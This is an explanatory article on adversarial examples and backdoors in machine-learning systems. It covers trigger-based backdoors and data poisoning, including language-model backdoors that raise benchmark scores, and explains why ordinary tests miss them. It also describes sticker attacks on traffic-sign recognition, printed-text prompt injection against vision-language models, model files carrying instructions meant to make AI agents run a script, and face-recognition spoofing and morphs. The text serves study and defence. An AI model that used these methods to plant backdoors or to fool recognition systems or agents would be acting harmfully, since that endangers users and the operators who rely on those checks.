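# Spoofed Inputs and Hidden Backdoors in Machine-Learning Systems

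## How a model can pass its tests and still fail on command

Machine-learning models sort images, recognise faces, filter network traffic and write software, and in each job somebody may profit from a wrong answer. An attacker can cause one on demand in two broad ways. The first is to alter what reaches the model, for instance by putting a sticker on a traffic sign so that a sound model misreads it. The second is to plant a backdoor in the model, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present. Some authors call a backdoor a trojan.

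*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack through training data to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It dates the first backdoor attack of this kind to 2017. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, later ran a multi-year programme on the problem, called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes backdoors that stay dormant during normal testing and activate when a specific trigger appears.

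### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "stop sign" or "speed limit", or a tissue sample "malignant" or "benign". Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which process an input in a series of layers. An image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The weights determine what the network does, and a large network has millions of them or more.

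Training sets the weights. The developer collects examples with known right answers and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those answers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper behind NIST's 2017 date, write this as a search for the weights that minimise

L(F(x₁), z₁) + L(F(x₂), z₂) + … + L(F(xₛ), zₛ)

Here F(x₁) is the network's output for the first example, z₁ is the correct label, and the loss L is a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. Developers don't write a rule for recognising a stop sign, and it is hard to extract one from millions of weights, so they judge a model by how it behaves on examples.

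Developers need fresh examples to test a model, because it can do well on its training data and badly elsewhere. They usually hold some data out of training as a test set. *The Accuracy of the Classifier*, a chapter of the online data-science textbook Inferential Thinking, shuffles the records of 683 patients who had had a breast lump examined, then uses 342 for training and 341 for testing. Its very simple classifier, which compares each new patient with the five most similar known cases, got 330 of the 341 held-out patients right, an accuracy of 96.8%. The textbook says to use the test set only once, at the end, because tuning a classifier against it biases the estimate of accuracy.

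The 96.8% estimates average performance on ordinary new patients of the same kind. That average doesn't matter to an attacker, who can choose the case.

### Three places to attack

In their notes for *Lecture 16* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) present the training and use of a model as a pipeline. A training algorithm takes in data and produces a model, which turns inputs into outputs. An attacker can interfere at any of these points.

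**Spoofing** touches only the input at the time of use. The weights stay exactly as the developer left them. In the mathematical version, the attacker takes an input x and searches for a second input x′, within a small distance ε of x, such that

M(x′) ≠ f(x)

where M is the model and f gives the right answer. An x′ found in this way is an adversarial example. NIST's term for the attack is evasion.

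In **data poisoning**, an attacker adds or alters some of the training examples, at most a fraction ε of them in the MIT notes' formulation. Someone else then trains a model on the result, and the training and every later step can be carried out honestly.

**Tampering** alters the training process or the finished model. The attacker may rewrite the training code, change its settings, control the random numbers it uses, or overwrite weights in the saved file. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that changing only the order of the training data may be enough to make a model underperform badly. NIST classifies control over a model's weights as "model poisoning", so its use of "poisoning" covers corrupted weights as well as corrupted data.

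A backdoor is the result of an attack, and both poisoning and tampering can produce one. Cruder poisoning attacks just lower a model's accuracy. For example, researchers who attacked early spam filters made up spam full of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail, which made it useless. Vassilev and colleagues observe that these attacks usually show up in the standard performance figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, and it needs no trigger.

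From the outside, a backdoor can look a lot like an adversarial example, since in both cases a small patch on an image flips the answer. But an adversarial example exploits a weakness left by normal training, which the attacker has to find, while a backdoor responds to a trigger the attacker chose before the model went into use. Reese and colleagues report that this resemblance caused trouble throughout TrojAI. Bad training added to the trouble, since a network that keeps misreading one class may have a backdoor or may simply be a poor network. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial examples. They argue that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs specially, so a backdoor is not a malfunction that better engineering would remove.

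### The two conditions of a backdoor

The 2017 paper describes a transaction in which a user sends a trainer the design of a network and gets back trained weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they test the model on a private set of examples and accept it only if its accuracy reaches a target a*. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a model that reaches a* on the private examples but answers every input containing the trigger differently from an honestly trained model.

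"Every input" is a strict demand, and experimenters measure shares instead. Let H be an honest model and B the backdoored one. Let τ(x) be the input x with the trigger added, and t the answer that the attacker wants. The two standard measures are then

clean accuracy: CA(M) = share of trigger-free test inputs x for which M(x) is correct

attack success rate: ASR(M) = share of triggered test inputs τ(x) for which M(τ(x)) = t

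and B contains a working backdoor if, for some small δ and η,

CA(B) ≥ CA(H) − δ  and  ASR(B) ≥ 1 − η

The definitions can be extended to other kinds of model. For a system that locates objects in pictures, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts the share of pictures containing the trigger in which the system misbehaves as intended, for example by missing an object.

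A single set of weights can classify ordinary images correctly and still misclassify images that contain a trigger. Gu and colleagues explain this by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only looks for the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classification when the trigger is found. The attacker cannot deliver this combined network because the user has specified the design. But the specified network usually has enough capacity for both tasks, so the attacker only has to find weights that perform them together.

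An attack success rate needs a baseline, since a model without the backdoor will sometimes give the answer t anyway. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore report both the final rate and how much it rose. Their main result is that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor while raising a model's clean performance on a benchmark, a public test developers use to compare models. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of three language tasks, two small language models and five attack scenarios. The attack success rate on held-out triggered inputs ranged from 82.33% to 100%, with 2% to 10% of the training examples poisoned.

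A developer who chooses training data by its effect on the score would thus have a reason to choose the poisoned set. It is less clear how strong that reason is, because the gain is measured against the starting model, and a clean version of the same data might have raised the score as much or more.

### Why ordinary test data miss the trigger

Suppose that a trigger turns up by chance in one ordinary input in a billion, so that p = 10⁻⁹. The probability that a test set of n inputs contains it at least once is

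1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np

as long as np is small. For 10,000 test inputs this comes to 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. For an even chance of meeting the trigger once, the tester would need about 690 million inputs.

Even if the trigger appeared once in a test set, it would barely change the measured accuracy. A classifier that is right 95% of the time makes about 500 errors on 10,000 inputs. The trigger would add one more, lowering accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, and nothing would distinguish that error from the others.

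Some triggers are more common. In two of their three tasks, Wu and colleagues used the subject of a text as the trigger, so any input on that subject set off the backdoor. If one input in a thousand is on the chosen subject, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten of them, and getting all ten wrong lowers accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A tester could find the pattern by sorting the errors by subject, but would need a reason to sort by that subject rather than another. A common trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because ordinary users will set it off too, and some of them will complain.

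Testers cannot realistically find a hidden trigger by trying every possible phrase. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁴ phrases of four tokens, or about 6 × 10¹⁸. Trying them all at a million phrases a second would take nearly 200,000 years, and a fifth token would multiply that by 50,000. The tester would also have to know what misbehaviour to look for. Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs. Practical detectors examine the model's weights or search backwards from the model for a likely trigger. For certain backdoors, however, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can distinguish the model from one without a backdoor.

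Better ordinary test data would not help much either. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes throughout that the defender has a trusted set of clean examples that were not used in training. The defender can use this set to measure clean accuracy reliably, but a backdoor does not change clean accuracy. In some of the benchmark scenarios, the defender lacks even a trusted set because the attacker supplies the test set.

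### Who can attack, and with what access

Attackers differ in what they can change and what they can read. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

| Party | What this party can change | What this party usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Part of the training data | Control over training |
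| Outside trainer | Training data, code, settings and weights | The buyer's private test data |
| Model repository, or a person who uploads to it | The saved weights and the files around them | Control over the user's later fine-tuning |
| Insider | Whatever the job gives access to, possibly everything | Cover from colleagues' checks and logs |
| Person in front of the camera | The input | Access to the data and the weights |

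Among attackers who act before the model is finished, the data supplier has the least control but may have the easiest access. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an attacker who puts a poisoned dataset on a public site such as GitHub and waits for somebody to train on it. Attackers can also exploit very large datasets, whose parts are sometimes hosted on many different web domains. Reese and colleagues recount a 2023 conference talk in which Will Pearce pointed out that some of these domains expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can serve altered content to every developer who still downloads from it.

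The MIT notes give the example of a bank that hires a startup to train a model for loan decisions. The startup delivers a working model but secretly keeps a key that lets it flip the decision for any customer by slightly altering their record. The startup has never seen the bank's private test data and doesn't need to, because a model that works well on ordinary customers will pass any ordinary test the bank runs.

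Anyone can download finished models from sites such as Hugging Face, the largest of them, and harmful uploads do reach users there. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), all five were disabled by 29 November 2026, although one of the files was still available that day from another service, Ollama. Two of the repositories carried Windows malware inside the model file, and the other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. This is conventional malware distributed with models, so the count doesn't show how many models have backdoors in their weights. The evidence on that question is only weak.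 TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but they warn against taking this as a guarantee of safety.

An insider starts with valid credentials and knows the systems. In the nearest thing to a public case, an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. The account comes from a Chinese news report that Reuters cited, and few details are public.

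Someone whose only access to a system is standing in front of its camera can still spoof it. That person can also help whoever planted a backdoor, because a backdoor does nothing until somebody presents the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A trainer who has planted a backdoor in a checkpoint's face-recognition model still needs someone to walk up to the checkpoint wearing the right pair of glasses, though that person doesn't need to know why the glasses work.

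## Altered traffic signs

Some image classifiers label a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign, although a driver would still recognize it as a stop sign. An attacker who knows the classifier can design the stickers to cause this error without tampering with the classifier itself. For *BadNets*, by contrast, Gu and colleagues built a sign classifier with a hidden trigger.

### Searching for an error nearby

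Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to make the loss small. An attacker who can read the weights can do the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input to make the loss large. For an input x with correct label z, the attacker tries to

maximise L(F(x′), z) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps x′ close enough to x that the right answer stays the same. Researchers usually measure the distance with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

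*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why a change too small to notice can matter, starting with a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier is given a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the 10,000 results and outputs "stop sign" if the total is positive. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for the image is +0.6.

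The attacker now lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each of these changes moves the total by only −0.0001. Together they move it by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

so the total drops from +0.6 to −0.4 and the answer flips. In general the shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. On an image of 10 × 10 pixels the same trick would move the total by just 0.01. Random changes of the same size do far less, because most of them cancel. Their typical effect is ε·m·√n, which in the large image is 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. This is why a model can cope with a noisy camera and still fail against a much fainter pattern that somebody has computed.

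Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they behave almost linearly around any given input. They computed the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel, and took one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This single step, with ε = 0.25, produced error rates of 99.9% for a one-layer classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network on a standard set of handwritten digits. Stronger attacks take many small steps and bring the image back inside the bound after each step.

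The one-step attack works, but that doesn't prove the assumption used to explain it, that a network is close to linear along the attack direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that a network's output bends more along that direction than along a random one.

### Why almost every input lies near an error

A different explanation ignores how the model works and uses only how often it is wrong. Suppose that inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Call the set of wrong ones E and its share of all strings μ(E). Let E_b be the set of strings from which somebody can reach E by flipping at most b bits. An inequality due to Talagrand, which Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use in their notes, then gives

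μ(E_b) ≥ 1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ(E)

For n = 10,000, μ(E) = 0.01 and b = 300, the right-hand side is about 0.988. So from nearly 99% of all inputs, an attacker can reach an error by flipping at most 3% of the bits, regardless of where the errors are. With a million bits, flipping 3,000 of them (0.3%) is enough.

Counting ones helps explain the result. A random string of 10,000 bits has about 5,000 ones, give or take 50. The errors would be as far as possible from the other strings if they were all among the strings with the most ones. But the top 1% of strings starts at about 5,116 ones, so an ordinary string is only about 116 bit flips away. So little of a high-dimensional space lies at its extremes that even a small share of the space has to extend almost to the middle. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

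Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a version for points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a model classifies a share p of the sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations, below which a share p of the curve lies. For p = 99% it is about 2.33. They also trained a network to tell two concentric spheres apart in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

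*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to any space with the concentration property. It first shows that half of the space must lie close to the errors, then that most of the space must lie close to that half. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) drops the requirement that the classifier make errors, provided that no class's examples are packed too densely into a small part of the space.

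All of these results assume that inputs spread fairly evenly through the space. The bit-string version needs the bits to be independent, and even then it covers most inputs, not all. Photographs don't fit this assumption, since neighbouring pixels usually match and a random grid of pixels looks like static. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same pictures at several resolutions and found that each class fills a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as the resolution rises. The theorems guarantee nothing under those conditions, yet attacks still became easier at higher resolution, and forcing one particular wrong answer was only a little harder than forcing any wrong answer. The paper leaves open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

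An earlier measurement also suggests that concentration explains at most part of the vulnerability of photograph classifiers. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limit that concentration alone places on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of about 14% could in principle hold attackers to about 29% success. Attackers succeeded on 53% of images against the leading robust model of the time, which had a similar error rate. For handwritten digits the two figures were close, at 8.3% and 10.7%. The theorems are therefore a poor reason to give up on robust image classifiers.

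### From pixels to stickers

An attacker who alters a physical sign cannot directly set the pixel values in the camera's image. The camera approaches the sign from changing distances and angles, in changing light. Printers reproduce only some colours, and they do so inexactly. The attacker cannot control the background, and the camera's sensor does not pick up very faint changes. Patterns computed for a single image usually fail under these conditions.

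Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by searching over many simulated views at once. If v is a random view, t the answer the attacker wants and d a measure of visible difference, their program tries to

maximise the average over v of [ log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

At each step, Expectation over Transformation draws a fresh batch of views of an object, with different rotations, distances, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. It calculates how the object's surface should change to fool the classifier in each view, then applies the average change. Changes that help from only one angle tend to cancel out, leaving those that work from most angles. Covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle with a surface computed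 this way. In 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in two.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to road signs. They averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated views. A mask confined the changes to sticker-shaped areas that looked like graffiti, and a penalty term discouraged colours that a printer couldn't reproduce.

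The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built. One, trained on 17 kinds of American sign, classified 91% of its test images correctly. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, classified 95.7% correctly. For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed a stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the driving tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started about 250 feet from the sign, drove at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the exact speed limit the researchers had chosen.

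| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with subtle changes | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | No figure |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

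These numbers became the standard illustration of the danger to self-driving cars, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the weights and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame in the expected way. When a program chose the crop more or less at random, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the classifiers were still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases. More importantly, neither classifier had to find the sign in the scene, which a car must do before it can classify the sign.

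### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described printed signs that consistently fooled the sign-recognition system of one commercial car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the fifteen best sellers in the United States. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which car gave which result.

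The team tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from registering the sign at all. They rebuilt three published methods, including a later version of the Eykholt stickers designed for models that locate objects. Because the cars' own models are secret, the team computed the stickers against two public models and hoped the effect would transfer. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one car recognising both. Testing these five pairs of car and sign with each method and public model gave 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times.

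In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks that transferred between models.

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason and found that most of the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still reacted as though the sign were there. For a car like that, stickers have to hide the sign during the whole approach, because a single glimpse is enough for the car to store it. A fake sign, on the other hand, has to fool the car only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let q be the attacker's chance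 of success in any one of them. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = qᵐ
chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of five stretches (q = 0.5, m = 5), it has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign throughout and a 97% chance of faking one at least once. Earlier papers averaged over frames and would have reported 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the Eykholt method with full access to the model, its average success of 56.8% per frame fell to a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign throughout. For another of the three methods, they estimated that a transferred attack had a 12.4% chance of hiding a sign and a 64.2% chance of faking one. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which is a rough assumption when the stickers and the light stay the same from one second to the next.

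Sign memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled did have it. Poor transfer is the more likely cause of many of the failures, because the stickers exploited errors in the public models that the cars' models may not have shared.

The test may also have been harder on the attacker than ordinary driving. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but about four seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the attack works in 80% of one-second stretches, the formula gives a 0.7% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 41% chance at 30 mph. The results also don't show what would happen with the original trick of turning a stop sign into a speed limit.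 That depends on whether a car lets a later reading of a sign overwrite an earlier one, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

The Eykholt stickers were specific to one sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes plain black or white stickers intended to work on many signs, so that an attacker does not have to compute a new pattern each time.

### Words that a model obeys

Vision-language models accept images and text and answer in text. They can read words in a picture, so an attacker can simply write words instead of computing a pattern. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that printed text placed in a scene misled several such models, including in physical tests on navigation tasks. Larger text generally worked better, which suits an attack on a moving machine because the words grow larger in its camera as it approaches.

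Rotating the text by 45 degrees sharply cut the attack's success rate for every model tested, although people can easily read text at that angle. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty with rotated text. If they are right, the protection is temporary, and a model that reads better will be easier to mislead in this way. Training a model to see more accurately would not help, because, unlike with the stickers, the model recognises what is in front of it but gives the words authority they should not have.

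### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence against computed patterns is to attack the model during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets this out as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over the weights the average of [ max of L(F(x′), z) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

For each batch of examples, the training program runs an attack on the current model, usually a multi-step one, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a one-step version on handwritten digits, which reduced the error rate under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, which fits the arithmetic of the linear example.

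Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because the program can only approximate the inner maximum, and a better attack may find errors that the training attack missed. Gilmer and colleagues note that errors still occur just beyond the distance used in training. Researchers have often overestimated their own defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and found that in most cases the published robustness figure was more than ten percentage points too high.

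RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images, and 75.28% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. Attackers therefore succeed on about 25% of images. This is below the 29% limit that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated for a model with more ordinary errors, but above the limit of about 18% that they estimated for an error rate of about 6%, close to this model's. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best figures are 78.80% on ordinary images and 62.12% under attack, with pixel changes limited to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of ordinary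 images right. Bunzel also found that, even when nobody attacks, the robust models are less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Training with less compute gives weaker results. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small network on CIFAR-10, using a fast training method with a safeguard against sudden loss of robustness. Without the safeguard, robustness collapsed in about half of the training runs.

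### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does provide a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, show it many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added, and use the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the leading answer comes up with probability at least p_A, and every other answer with probability at most p_B, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

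R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

The reason is that moving the image a little moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much, however erratic the underlying classifier is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) finds, conversely, that a classifier which often fails on noisy copies of an image must misclassify some image close to most of those copies. It also finds that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helps mainly by reducing errors in noise.

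The guarantee covers every possible attack within the radius. It ensures only that the answer will stay the same, and a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. The program estimates the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being false, which the user can set in advance. Cryptographers have also considered smoothing as a remedy for planted backdoors, but it reduces accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was provably right on 49% of images under any attack within that radius, and right on 67% of unaltered images. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

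These measurements show little about how well either defence would work against stickers. Changing one pixel value from black to white is a change of length 1, and changing 100 values this way has a length of 10, over three times the largest radius in those experiments. Stickers are even more clearly outside the 8/255 bound, which allows only a small change to each pixel, because they change a few pixels by a large amount.

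Some researchers therefore test defences on actual signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a vision-language model to help train small sign classifiers. The researchers attached two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances, the farthest 4.58 metres. Four classifiers trained in the ordinary way read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 attempts, and their counterparts trained with the new method did so in 12 of 16. The sample is tiny, and a moving car would need to read the sign from farther away than any of the photographs were taken. The researchers also designed the bars to fool other, fixed models. They leave to future work the case of an attacker who can read the new classifiers' weights and design stickers for them.

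## Face recognition at a checkpoint

An automated passport gate photographs a traveller, reads the photo stored in the passport and opens if the two appear to show the same person. Its model's training data does not include most of the people who use the gate, so the model cannot choose a name from a fixed list, as a sign classifier chooses a sign. An attacker can fool the gate by presenting a misleading face or passport photo, or by altering the model that compares the two photos.

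### How a gate compares two faces

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, describe the usual design. A network turns each photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. FaceNet, the network they tested, takes in 76,800 numbers (a colour image of 160 × 160 pixels) and puts out 512. Training pushes photos of one person towards the same direction in this 512-dimensional space, and photos of different people towards different directions. The program scales both embeddings to length 1 and computes

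D = ‖y₁ − y₂‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. If D is below a threshold, the program declares a match.

Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, which gives D ≈ 2. Embeddings of the same person's photos also differ in direction. If each one points 30 degrees away from the person's average direction, and these deviations are unrelated, two of them are about 41 degrees apart, with D = 0.5. A threshold of 1 would easily separate such pairs from strangers. Real embeddings are less regular, so some strangers match and some genuine pairs fail.

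The operator sets the threshold by deciding how often strangers may match. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a running evaluation of blended face photos, uses a rate of one pair in 10,000. That may be fine for comparing one traveller with one passport, but watchlists need a stricter threshold. A camera that checks each passer-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people makes 10,000 comparisons, so at the same threshold an innocent passer-by would have about a 63% chance of matching somebody.

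An impostor at a passport gate needs a face image whose embedding is close to that of the passport photo, while a person on a watchlist needs one far enough from their own stored embedding, in any direction. A stricter match threshold makes it harder for the impostor to pass and easier for the person on the watchlist to go unrecognized. NIST's face-recognition testers call these two aims impersonation and evasion, a narrower use of "evasion" than in the agency's taxonomy of attacks.

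### Glasses, masks and screens

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. They computed the patterns as adversarial examples, like the stickers on traffic signs, and counted an identification only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. Chen, Liu and colleagues wrote in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) that the tests used only a small dataset and that each wearer needed a specially made pair. At a border, an officer can also ask a traveller to take the glasses off.

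Cruder methods include wearing a mask or holding up a photo or a tablet. These are called presentation attacks, and software for detecting them is often called a liveness check. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 such programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine images. The table shows the share of attacks the best program missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images.

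| Attack | Missed, looking for impersonation | Missed, looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

These are the best results for each attack, often from different programs, and most of the 82 programs did much worse. The mask result is based on 207 images, so a program with a true miss rate of 1% could still have missed none. NIST named only attacks that several developers could detect, so the named rows make the field look better than it is. Every program made more errors on the zoomed images, presumably because they cut out the edge of the paper or tablet, which is an easy clue. An attacker can remove the same clue by holding a large screen close to the camera.

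A gate could do better than these figures because the programs analysed only stored images and videos, whereas a gate can also measure depth, use infrared light or prompt the traveller to turn their head. Averaging the scores of four good programs also gave better results than the best single program on every type of impersonation attack.

None of the tests covered injected video, in which the attacker feeds a file into the software in place of the camera's signal. Injected video has no paper edge or rubber mask to detect. Ngan and colleagues are particularly concerned about it on personal devices, where software cannot readily tell a virtual camera from a real one. At a gate, the attacker would need access to the equipment behind the camera, so it is much easier to send a false picture from their own phone when applying for the passport.

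### One passport for two people

A morph is a photo that blends two or more faces. If a passport office accepts one, more than one person can use the resulting passport, and a forgery check won't catch this because the document is genuine. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, point out that free phone apps can make morphs, and that the most convincing ones combine people of the same sex and of similar age and race.

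The embedding geometry gives a rough idea of why this works. In the earlier example, D is 0.5 for two photos of one person and about 2 for photos of strangers. If the morph's embedding lies halfway between those of the two source photos, a new photo of either person is about 58 degrees from it, with D ≈ 0.94, so both people pass at a threshold of 1. A threshold of 0.9 would stop them, but it would also turn away more genuine travellers with old or poor photos. If the two people look alike, their embeddings are closer together and the morph is closer to both.

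Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a May 2026 talk in which Mei Ngan compared face recognition algorithms from leading developers over seven years. The algorithms had become much less likely to reject pairs of photos of the same person, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

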